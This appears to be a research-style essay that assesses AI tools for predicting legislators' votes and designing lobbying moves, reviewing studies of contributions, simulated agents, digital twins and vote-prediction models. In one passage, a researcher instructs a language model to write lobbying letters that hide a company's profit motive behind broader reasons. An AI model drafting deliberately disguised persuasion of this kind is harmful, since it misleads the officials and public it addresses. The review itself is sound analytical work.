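Groups that held a fundraiser for a senator had almost four times the odds of securing a piece of microlegislation. The association was stronger in the obscure amendment stage than in public votes and debates, and stronger where legislators had no firm preference.

These differences are large, but they support the microlegislator less well than its designers suggested. The designers wrote that contributions raised an amendment's chances of passing. Several of the university's figures, however, measure whether a senator *offered* an amendment, which is much easier, and most of the innocuous-looking phrases that were associated with special-interest money never reached the bill. The rise from 7 to 26 per cent is also less useful for forecasting than it looks, because someone who knew only whether a group had contributed should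 still predict "no" every time, and would be right about three times in four even for the contributors.

A harder problem is that lobbyists choose whom to pay. McKay's separate article *What do campaign contributions buy?* found that health lobbyists gave most to the members drafting the act, while they were drafting it. *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, using 75 million American records, likewise found that interest groups donate to legislators they expect to matter to their later lobbying. If lobbyists also pick senators who are already sympathetic, contributions and favourable amendments will appear together even if the money changes nothing. A model could learn this correlation perfectly and still give bad advice, because a client who followed it and paid an unsympathetic senator might get nothing back.

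Researchers disagree about how much influence political donations buy. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* describes a study in which Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch found no evidence that contributions bring corporations big benefits. Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski argued that if interest groups buy votes, the distribution of vote outcomes and the flow of donations should both show a break at the point where a bill just passes. They looked at two decades of House votes and did find a link between narrow passage and well-timed contributions.

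Experiments avoid the problem of selection because researchers choose at random whom to lobby. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with real lobbyists in two American state legislatures. In the first, a veterans' advocate briefed randomly chosen members of a southern chamber on pending bills. Members publicly supported 13.5 per cent of the bills on which he was assigned to brief them, against 16.3 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a legislative staffer gave the same information to other members, their support reached 26.7 per cent. Much of that gap came from which bills the staffer happened to draw, but about four percentage points remained after adjustment. In the other three experiments, lobbyists emailed around 200 legislators in a northern state to ask for supportive tweets, again with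 no detectable effect.

Camp and colleagues tested the effect of information, so their results don't contradict McKay's on money. They do support the graph design's distinction between kinds of edges, because the same facts had an effect when they came from a nonpartisan legislative staffer but no detectable effect when they came from a lobbyist.

Even a correct estimate of what contributions did in 2009 would not be enough to predict what a new move would do now, because other people would react to it. Michael Munger, who reviewed McKay's book for the Independent Institute, compared lobbying to a tug of war in which each side recruits more pullers whenever the other does, so the rope hardly moves. If one company used a microlegislator and won, its competitors would buy one too, and the old data would no longer describe the contest.

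### Nay's lobbying experiment

John Nay, then at Stanford, tested a small part of such a system before the microlegislator article appeared, in an experiment described in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023). He gave a language model the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its own business, and had it classify whether the bill might be relevant to the company. When the model classified a bill as potentially relevant, it drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor asking for changes.

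Always answering "not relevant" would have been right for 70.9 per cent of the 485 pairs of bills and companies. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from November 2022, scored 75.1 per cent, about twenty more correct answers than that baseline. Its predecessor scored 52.2 per cent. Nay called the newer model relatively well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. But in the 433 cases where it put its confidence above 90 out of 100, it was right only 79 per cent of the time.

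The model's letters were worse. Writing for a drug company, it supported a bill that would make the government negotiate drug prices. Nay then reminded it that companies generally dislike regulation and want higher profits, and told it to hide that motive behind broader reasons. The next letter still praised the bill, but asked that negotiators take research and marketing costs into account. This letter was recognisable as lobbying, but Nay had to explain the client's interests first.

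The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, includes a similar task. The task measures whether a model can spot a bill that matters to a company, which is part of impact assessment, but not whether the model can predict what the bill's sponsor will agree to.

### What language models have replaced, and what is still missing

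In 2021 the design assumed that engineers would convert political information into tables. Language models can now do much of that work. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), researchers gathered votes, speeches, manifestos and press releases from Swiss politics. They used one model to read scanned pages, another to translate them into English, and a third to build a knowledge graph of lawmakers, a network of facts much like the one Sanders and Schneier described. The third model was GPT-4o mini, which was already old. They chose it because its training data ends in October 2023 and so could not include reports of later votes. Preventing such leakage may therefore mean giving up the strongest models. Specialised models are also still in use. In *The GELATO Dataset for Legislative NER*, Flynn, Obiso and Newman (2026) trained smaller models to find names and other entities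 in bills, and used general-purpose models only for the finer classification.

The proposal component hardly needs special training any more. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, noted that AI was already writing law, since this takes only one legislator or assistant using a chatbot to draft a bill. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that companies now sell such tools to state and federal governments. For impact assessment, a current model can read an amendment and explain in prose who would gain from it, but a reliable dollar figure still requires an economic model and the affected company's accounts.

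However, reading the available records better does not fill the gaps in them. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, observed that few legislatures systematically publish what interest groups lobby for on each bill, and used data from three American states that record it. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) came close to the hidden-edge idea by comparing lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and amendments. It checked the links it inferred against retweets and meetings, which reveal little about a relationship that both sides want to hide. McKay's schedules and fundraising records reveal more, but they cover one reform over about sixteen months.

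The most useful data probably exist already, but the people who hold them have no reason to publish them. Party whips, the members who count votes for their leaders, keep private lists of how colleagues say they will vote, and often know what would change a colleague's mind. A mediocre model given such a list might well forecast a close vote better than an excellent model given every speech but no list.

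## Simulating individual people: interview-based agents and Centaur

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI program interviewed ordinary Americans for two hours each, and a language model used each transcript to predict how that person would answer other questions. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a language model on ten million choices that people had made in psychology experiments, so that it would predict human choices in general.

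### Agents built from interviews

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, race, education and other characteristics. The interview script came from an existing sociological project, so nobody could have tailored it to the later tests. The interview began with the participant's life story and moved on to subjects such as race and policing. The interviewing program generated about 80 follow-up questions per person during the interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

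Turning a transcript into an agent required no training:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the transcript in four roles (psychologist, behavioural economist, political scientist and demographer) and wrote up to 20 observations in each.
2. When a new question arrived, the model picked the most suitable expert and retrieved that expert's notes.
3. It then received the whole transcript, the notes and the question, and described what sort of person would choose each possible answer.
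4. It considered why this participant might choose each one, and made a prediction.

The participants themselves answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the same 44 questions about personality. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

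### What "85 per cent as accurate" means

The second round was necessary because people don't always repeat their answers. On the General Social Survey, participants gave the same answer both times to 81.25 per cent of the questions. Their agents matched 68.85 per cent of the first-round answers. The claim that the agents were 85 per cent as accurate as people repeating their own answers comes from dividing 68.85 by 81.25.

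| Source of the answers | Share matched | Out of 177 questions | Divided by 81.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27% | 48 | 0.33 |
| Agent given age, race, gender and ideology | about 58% | 102 | 0.71 |
| Agent given the interview | 69% | 122 | 0.85 |
| The same person two weeks later | 81% | 144 | 1.00 |

Random guessing already scores 0.33 on this scale, which makes every method look better than it is. It is fairer to say that a two-hour interview produced about 20 more correct answers out of 177 than four demographic facts did.

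Park and colleagues later found that some of the survey questions were also too easy, because 24 of them nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. In a 2026 revision they removed the duplicates and replaced GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The new model matched 69.4 per cent of answers using the interview, 69.3 per cent using the person's other survey answers, and 72.8 per cent using both. The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because the removed questions were among the easiest, but two years of rapid progress in language models had not produced a dramatic improvement.

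The original agents did worse on personality, where the normalised correlation was 0.80, and worse still on the economic games, where it was 0.66. In one game, participants divided five dollars with a stranger, and in another they decided whether to cooperate with someone who might not reciprocate. Participants' inconsistency can't explain the poor result, because their behaviour in the two rounds correlated at 0.99. Each person's correlation rests on only five decisions, so these figures are rough. The interviews clearly helped the agents predict what people would say, but in the games the average error was about the same whether the agent had read the interview or only the demographic facts. A vote in Congress is more like a decision in these games than a survey answer, since it has consequences for the person who casts it.

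In the experiments, the same four of five effects appeared among both the participants and the agents. The sizes of the effects correlated at 0.98, but one effect was ten times larger than any other, and with only five points a single outlier can produce a correlation that high. The effects were also exaggerated among the agents. In an experiment on how power affects trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among agents. A lobbyist who used these agents to choose between two arguments might well pick the better one, but would badly overestimate how much difference it made.

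### How Binz and colleagues trained Centaur

Binz and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants, and rewrote them as text. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and gradually learns which one pays better. The collection, called Psych-101, records each choice in order.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Fine-tuning means continuing a trained model's training on narrower data. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of human choices, not on reproducing the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

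The main test used the tenth of participants whom Binz and colleagues had held out of the training data. Further tests replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third slot machine, or used logic problems based on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The paper reports log-likelihoods, which can be converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people actually made.

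| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third slot machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur won every comparison here, and among the familiar experiments for which Binz and colleagues had built a specialised model, it beat that model in all but one. The margins are useful but modest. The logic result is weak in absolute terms, because blind guessing would have done as well if the problems kept the five options of an ordinary LSAT question. In the main test, Centaur's input also included all of the participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. A legislative hacker seldom has comparable data, because legislators don't face the same trick many times in a row.

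Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own previous answers instead of a person's. In a task that separates two styles of learning, its simulated runs included both styles and mixtures of them, as real participants' runs do. This is a harder test than predicting a person's next choice, but they reported it for only three types of experiment.

### Whether Centaur understands the task

Nature published the Centaur study, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in July 2025, and critics soon questioned what the model had learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that it had overfitted, picking up statistical cues peculiar to its training data. They altered its input to test whether it relied on the instructions. A model that relies on them should predict no better than chance when they are removed or falsified, so one that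 still predicts well must be using something else. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* separately raised a similar suspicion.

One possible shortcut is to predict that people will repeat their past choices. Someone who has chosen the left-hand machine nine times in a row will probably choose it again, and a model can predict this without knowing that the machines pay out money.

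The original paper contains a partial defence. Centaur still predicted people's choices when the story changed from spaceships to carpets, which it should not have done if it had only memorised particular experiments. It also predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but managed only 35 per cent for an artificial player with matching statistics, which suggests it had learned something specific to humans. Neither result is conclusive, because Centaur may have learned only people's habits of repeating and switching choices. Those habits would survive a change of story, and may also be what distinguishes people from the artificial player. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to the further inference that a model that reproduces people's behaviour shares the mechanisms that produce it.

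A model can forecast people's behavior without sharing the mechanisms of human thought, but it must take the task instructions into account. A hack changes what a familiar vote does, so a model that had learned only that the majority usually votes for House rules would have missed Kevin Kiley's objection to the calendar-day clause.

Centaur has also done poorly on other kinds of question. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets on how groups of people answered questions, and scored models on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely and 100 is perfect. Centaur scored 8.54, while the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model, which had no special training on psychology experiments, scored 16.56.

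### Digital twins on new questions

Most of the tests Park and colleagues used are well known, so descriptions of them may have been in a language model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group at Columbia University that included Olivier Toubia, avoided much of this problem by designing new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their agents, called digital twins, worked from a person's written answers to more than 500 questions instead of an interview. The group invited the same people back for 19 further studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. A total of 1,784 people took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions.

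| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The full set of answers gave no statistically significant advantage over the 14 facts on this measure, but it did raise the correlation, so the twins reflected differences between people somewhat better.

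A correlation of 0.2 is still very low. Suppose you use the twins to predict which of two randomly chosen people is keener on a proposal. If the answers follow a bell curve, the prediction will be right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other settings, but the best correlation they got was 0.232. The twins did worse than average on political questions, among others.

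This result seems to conflict with the figures that Park and colleagues reported because the two groups calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues took one person at a time and compared answers across questions. An agent can score well on that measure by reproducing likes and dislikes that nearly everyone shares. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across people, so an agent scores well only if it predicts how people differ. The second measure is the relevant one for finding the three members who might break with their party.

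On a question about feeling a lack of control over one's life, the correlation was 0.105 for twins built from demographic facts and 0.555 for twins built from the full answers, probably because the earlier questionnaires covered similar ground. A twin built from answers about tariffs might likewise do much better on a tariff vote than these twins did on average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which analysed the same twins, warns against treating the correlations it found as an upper limit for every design. It also cautions that a test on past studies can't establish that twins would work on new concepts or future interventions, and a novel hack would be one of those.

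### Predicting groups is easier

Simulated answers are more useful for averages, though there too the results vary. In SimBench the models predict how a whole group's answers divide between the options, with no attempt to identify who gave which. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of equal shares)

where error means the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match reality. (The published scores use the average error of equal shares over a whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose 70 per cent of a group would support a bill and 30 per cent would not. Equal shares would be off by 20 points. A model that predicted 58 to 42 would be off by 12, and would score 40.

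The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, finished at about that level with a score of 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help. Models were better at predicting stated opinions than choices between risky options or in moral dilemmas, which fits the poor results Park and colleagues got in the economic games. The five models compared scored lower when asked about a particular group instead of the general population, by about 1 point for groups defined by gender, 5 for political groups and 10 for groups defined by religiosity.

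Those models are now old, and newer ones presumably do better, because SimBench scores rose with performance on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a specialised system, small enough to run on a laptop, against recent Claude models. On 400 opinion-survey items, the system got the direction of group differences right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 76.8 per cent for a statistical model using demographic data. But simple baselines are also strong in this field. On questions new to the system, it misplaced about 4.5 per cent of answers, while using the national figure for every group misplaced 5.6 per cent.

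The twins were less reliable even on averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compared to the error from surveying only about ten people. The twins were more favourable to regulating fees and surcharges than the people they modelled. They were also more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare, so a lobbyist who tested a healthcare amendment on them would have overestimated its support.

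### Three recurring errors

The most common error is too little variety. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Hu and colleagues traced part of this problem to the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. This training improved predictions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were most divided, because it made models favour a single best answer.

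Underestimating how much members differ can hide defections in a legislature. In an invented example, a majority party has 218 members whose support for a bill averages 65 on a scale of 100, and anyone below 50 votes no. If support follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 15 members will defect. A simulation with the right average but a standard deviation of 5 would predict no defections.

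Stereotyping is a different problem, in which the differences between simulated people follow their demographic labels too closely. One man in Park and colleagues' study was a Republican who strongly supported his party on immigration and drug policy, but also favoured abortion rights and legal marijuana. An agent told only his party, race, gender and age would probably get the last two wrong. His interview included both views, and interviews narrowed the gap in accuracy between ideological groups from 12.35 percentage points to 7.85. Peng and colleagues' twins gained less from their extra information. Their answers were closer to those of twins given only demographic facts than to those of the actual people, with average differences of 0.132 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. A legislative hacker would learn little more from a stereotyped simulation of a senator than from the rule "everyone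 votes with their party".

Models are also sensitive to the wording and setup of a question. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which describes the dataset behind the twins, includes a study in which people decided whether to buy products at various prices. It reports that the twins' demand rose as prices fell, as expected, but that this pattern broke down when the products were free. Setting the price to zero apparently made the model treat the question as a different kind of problem.

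Familiarity can have a similar effect. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which is called the default effect. Peng and colleagues found a strong default effect among the twins in a well-known version of the experiment, but none in a new version they designed. Leakage probably explains the difference, since published accounts of the well-known version include its result. A simulated legislature could mislead a hacker in the same way. It might react realistically to a filibuster, which appears often in the model's training data, but wrongly to an equivalent trick that nobody has tried.

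### Which kind of prediction a legislative hack needs

A hack that relies on a common habit, such as not reading long bills, only requires predicting how legislators behave on average. Such predictions would also have helped a lot with the Powell amendment, since an error about one northern Democrat would have mattered little if an opposite error cancelled it out.

A close vote leaves little room for errors to cancel. In February 2026, Republican leaders had to win over two of three named holdouts. If a forecaster is right about each wavering member 70 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will be right about all three only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The leaders also needed to know what would change each member's mind, which none of these studies tested directly. In the experiments, which came closest, the agents reproduced the direction of an average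 effect but exaggerated its size.

Legislators are in some ways easier to predict than survey participants, because they have long public records and their parties and voters limit what they can do. Researchers have therefore tried simulating named politicians as agents too. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for educated and well-paid people, but less accurate for people with strong political views.

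The private information is harder to obtain. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, and the participants had no particular reason to mislead the interviewer. A wavering House member has good reasons not to tell a lobbyist's program the least she would accept for her vote. If she did agree to an interview, she might treat it as the start of the bargaining.

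## Simulating legislators: predicted votes in Congress and the European Parliament

Political scientists were predicting legislators' votes long before language models existed, and their standard method needs only a record of past votes. Simulating a legislator as an agent with a biography and reasons for its choices is worth the extra effort only if it predicts votes better than both that method and the simple rule that everyone votes with their party.

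### The spatial model

The standard method is the spatial model, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal applied to Congress in the 1980s. As in McKelvey's theorem, each legislator has an ideal point, usually a position on a single line from left to right. The bill and the status quo, which continues if the bill fails, also have positions on this line. Legislators tend to vote for whichever is nearer to their ideal point.

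Let x be a legislator's ideal point, y the position of the bill and n the position of the status quo. In a common version of the model, the probability of a yes vote is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w[(x − n)² − (x − y)²]))

The part in square brackets is positive when the bill is nearer to the member's own position than the status quo is. The number w sets how strongly distance affects the vote. If w is zero, every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, and if w is very large, members almost always vote for the nearer option.

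Suppose the line runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, the bill is at −0.2, the status quo is at 0.6 and w is 5. The midpoint between the bill and the status quo is 0.2, so the model predicts that members to the left of it will vote yes and those to the right will vote no.

| Ideal point | Nearer option | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Bill | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | Bill | 69% |
| 0.3 | Status quo | 31% |

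The first member is safe. The other two sit close to the halfway point, and the model has much less to offer on them.

A program estimates the positions by adjusting them until the formula fits the recorded votes as closely as possible. With only one dimension, the formula correctly classifies more than four-fifths of the individual votes in the history of Congress, and more than nine-tenths in recent Congresses. But the party-line rule now does nearly as well, because when the parties disagree, members side with their own party roughly nine times out of ten, and often more.

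Classifying past votes is also easier than forecasting, because the program uses the votes on a bill to estimate the bill's position. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, 2025) set a harder test for the 118th House by hiding a random fifth of the individual votes, but the models could usually still use other members' votes on the same bill. Before a vote, a forecaster has to estimate the bill's position from its text, its sponsors and the politics around it.

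Protest votes cause a different problem for simple spatial models. A left-wing member may vote against a moderate bill because it does too little. This puts her on the same side as the right, so such a model will tend to place her nearer the centre than she is. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) offers a version of these models designed to withstand such votes and applies it to the House of 2019 to 2022. A killer amendment produces the same kind of opposition from both left and right.

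### Agents instead of points

Li, Gong and Jiang (2025), in *Political Actor Agent*, replaced ideal points with simulated agents for 432 members of the US House. Their system works in three steps:

1. It builds a profile of each member from Wikipedia and congressional records. The profile covers party, committees and education, the income and population of the district, the bills the member has sponsored, and 20 earlier votes.
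2. A language model considers the bill from three points of view: what the member thinks is right, what the district wants and what the party's leaders want. It then combines these into a vote for, a vote against or an abstention.
3. The leaders go first. They are the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the committee behind the bill and members of any caucus concerned with its subject. The system includes their predicted votes in the instructions for everyone else.

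Li and colleagues sorted the votes of the 117th and 118th Houses by date and tested predictions on the later ones. They trained the rival methods on the earlier votes but gave the agents only their 20 sample votes from that set.

| Accuracy when the training share of the votes was | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal points learned from bill texts | 80.9% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| UPPAM, the best earlier method | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
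| Agents using Llama 3 70B | 85.9% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Agents using GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 91.3% | 92.1% |

The agents had a clear advantage when data were scarce, which would help in predicting the votes of newly elected members. With more data, their lead over the best earlier method shrank to 0.4 points. Li and colleagues did not report a party-line baseline, so it's hard to say how much better the agents' 92 per cent accuracy is than assuming that members vote with their party. An error rate of 8 per cent means about 35 wrong predictions in a vote of 432 members, far more than the three votes by which House leaders lost the tariff rule of February 2026.

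The team then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell from 91.8 to 80.7 per cent without the leaders' votes, and to 82.9 without the members' personal information, which includes party. It fell only to 90.9 without the description of the district. The agents therefore relied heavily on party and leadership, as real members do, so an error in predicting the leaders' votes would carry over to the predictions for other members.

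Li and colleagues tested for leakage. Accuracy was still 90.8 per cent when they replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, and 90.1 per cent when they swapped the names of members with different views. The model was evidently not just looking up each name in its memory, but it could still have recognised a famous bill from its content, or a member from the rest of the profile. The Wikipedia pages dated from March 2024, after many of the votes in the dataset, and a politician's page often mentions how he or she voted on controversial issues.

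The risk is easier to see in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), which built virtual members from politicians' tweets. Its example is the American Rescue Plan Act. The House passed the act in March 2021, but the virtual members had access to tweets from as late as the end of 2022, and many politicians had tweeted about the act by then. The example was also easy, because assuming that all members voted with their party correctly predicts every House vote on final passage except one.

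### Votes held after the training data end

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested models on 47 important votes from 2024 to guard against leakage. Its main model was Llama 3.1 70B, whose developer says the training data end before the first of these votes.

The European Parliament is harder to simulate than Congress. Its members belong to national parties, which sit together in larger European groups, and a party can disagree with its group. Kreutner and colleagues told the model each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. They described each proposal using the speeches that the groups' representatives had made about it in the chamber, in random order and without the speakers' names. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing "for", "against" or "abstain".

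They scored it on 27,770 individual votes with a weighted F1 score. For each of the three options, F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right, with recall (R), the share of the actual votes for it that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The weighted score is the average across the options, with common options counting for more. About 77 per cent of the votes were "for", so always predicting "for" would be right about 77 per cent of the time but would score only 0.666, because it would miss every vote against and every abstention.

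The stronger baseline used a small language model to classify whether each group's spokesperson spoke for or against the proposal, and predicted that the whole group would vote that way. Unlike the agents, it had information about which group each speech came from, which gave it an advantage.

| Group | Agents | Always "for" | Follow the spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Parliament | 0.793 | 0.666 | 0.762 |
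| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.892 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.823 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.536 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 | 0.454 |

Overall, the agents predicted votes only slightly better than the alternatives. For the liberals, they did no better than a rule that ignores the proposal, and for the centre-right, the spokesperson's speech was a better predictor. Most of the improvement over always predicting "for" came from the groups on the right, though the agents' scores for those groups were still poor.

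Most of a persona's value came from the member's national party. With a smaller Llama model, the member's name alone scored 0.681. Adding the party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. With a large model, summaries of the members' Wikipedia pages did slightly worse than the short list of facts.

This is probably the best available test of individual votes, but it doesn't fully prevent leakage. Kreutner and colleagues had to trust the developer's stated end date for the training data, and they note that the data may include earlier votes on similar proposals. For example, the 47 include the EU's AI Act. Parliament had already voted on its own version in June 2023, so the model may have learned the groups' positions on much the same law.

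Few published tests seem to have repeated this precaution with votes from 2025 or 2026. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-Bench*, tried to do so for whole bills and other policy measures, and the difficulty they had partly explains why such tests are rare. A bill's success is visible at once, but a stalled bill counts as a failure only when the legislature's term ends, which can take two years. For a leakage-free test, they found only three measures that had definitely failed. They therefore recorded 68 predictions in advance, to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

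In Le and colleagues' results so far, a rule that considered only a measure's jurisdiction predicted outcomes better than a model given the measure's text. The rule scored 0.86 and the model 0.80 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on adopted and failed measures. Adding dated events from before the measure raised the model's score to 0.89. The researchers mainly used a version of GPT-3.5 with training data ending in September 2021, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

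They also found that detailed descriptions of the interests of companies, agencies and other parties didn't reliably help models predict how a policy would affect those parties. The descriptions improved the scores of two models and made a third much worse. Examples of past behaviour helped more consistently. A similar pattern may hold for legislators, since Li and colleagues' agents lost nearly as much accuracy without the 20 past votes as without the personal information. But when Li and colleagues put the entire training record into the profiles, accuracy fell as the record grew.

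### Abstentions and defections

Abstentions made up about 6 per cent of the votes in the European Parliament study, and the best model almost never predicted one. Qwen, a Chinese model, predicted abstentions more often, but only about one in eight of those predictions was right. It identified fewer than one in ten of the real abstentions.

These errors can change a result. If a proposal needs more votes for than against, every opponent who abstains instead of voting no makes it easier to pass. Getting a few opponents to abstain may also be easier than winning them over. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that members abstain when their national party, which controls whether they can stand again, disagrees with their European group, which controls their careers in Parliament. An agent's instructions can describe both pressures, but the agent isn't subject to either.

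The model also had difficulty predicting who would defect. The simulated groups were nearly as divided as the real ones, with a typical value of 0.08 on a measure of internal disagreement, compared with 0.10 in reality. But the simulated dissenters were often the wrong members. In the centre-left and liberal groups, the model usually predicted the group's position correctly, and most of its errors were about members who broke with that position. A lobbyist could use the simulation to estimate roughly how many members would defect, but not which ones.

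In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave models the speech a member had made about a proposal and asked how that member voted. On a test with equal numbers of votes for and against, GPT-4o was right 84.2 per cent of the time with the speech and 50.4 per cent of the time without it, which is about chance. Predictions that ignored the speech and assumed each member voted with the majority of his or her group on that proposal would have been right 88.3 per cent of the time.

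Nobody can use that last rule before the vote, because it requires the group's actual decision. It still suggests that predicting a group's decision matters more than reading what a member has said. GPT-4o also made some basic errors. It took the remark "Of course, the Commission never makes mistakes" literally, and it read complaints about a policy's slow progress as opposition to the policy. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The test excluded abstentions. Also, a speech in the final debate comes too late to help anyone draft the proposal.

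### Plausible senators

Agents that talk to each other might capture pressures that a single prediction misses. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* tried this by using GPT-3.5 to simulate six members of the Intelligence Committee. The model also wrote the senators' profiles, and some of what it wrote was generic. Marco Rubio's policies, for example, aimed at "advancing economic growth and strengthening America's role in the world", a description that would fit most of his colleagues. Each agent kept a memory of the discussion, and the agents debated for three rounds about either the war in Ukraine or what new law the country needed.

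A high-school government teacher and a former congressional staffer rated the believability of ten runs from 0 to 10. The two raters' scores averaged 8.1 and 6.8 for the Ukraine debates, and 6.4 and 7.2 for the debates about new laws. When the researchers announced that Russia was about to overrun Ukraine, the agents agreed on a package of military and humanitarian aid, with oversight of the money.

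The study did not compare the agents' decisions with real ones. Agent Rubio called for substantial military aid and was satisfied with the package. The real Rubio voted against the Senate's foreign aid package of April 2024, which included military aid for Ukraine, and complained that it did nothing about the US border. The invented emergency might have changed his mind, so his vote doesn't refute the simulation. But the agent debated Ukraine in isolation, whereas the senator tied it to the border, and many legislative hacks work by tying issues together.

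### Thirteen undecided members

Even a very accurate model of individual votes may not let a legislative hacker predict whether a bill will pass. Suppose all 435 House members vote, so a bill needs 218 votes. The model correctly predicts, with certainty, 210 supporters and 212 opponents. The other 13 members are undecided, and the bill needs at least eight of them.

If each of the 13 votes yes with probability p, independently of the others, the bill passes with probability

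P(pass) = Σ C(13, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹³⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to k = 13

where C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 13. At p = 0.65 this comes to about 0.72. At p = 0.55 it comes to about 0.43.

The model's best guess for each undecided member is yes, because yes is more likely than no. If the chance of a yes is 65 per cent, the model will get four or five of these members wrong on average, which makes it right about 99.0 per cent of the House. If the chance is 55 per cent, it will get about six wrong and be right about 98.7 per cent. Its accuracy is practically the same, but the bill will probably pass at 65 per cent and probably fail at 55 per cent.

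At 55 per cent, the best guesses add up to a prediction that the bill will pass by 223 to 212, even though it is more likely to fail. A forecaster needs good probabilities for the undecided members, but neither Li and colleagues nor Kreutner and colleagues reported how reliable their systems' probabilities were.

The calculation also assumes that the 13 decide independently, which legislators rarely do. If they all follow the same faction leader, the bill passes whenever the leader supports it, so its chance of passing is 65 or 55 per cent.

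| Chance that each undecided member votes yes | Members decide separately | Members move as one |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 55% | 0.43 | 0.55 |

When members' votes all move together, the bill is less likely to pass in the first case and more likely to pass in the second. Real members' votes usually fall somewhere between that and full independence. Suppose there is an even chance that a newspaper will expose a provision hidden in the bill. Each undecided member is 85 per cent likely to vote yes without the story and 45 per cent likely with it, so the average is still 65 per cent. But the bill passes with probability 0.99 without the story and 0.18 with it, or about 0.59 overall. A model that got every member's average right but treated their votes as independent would estimate 0.72.

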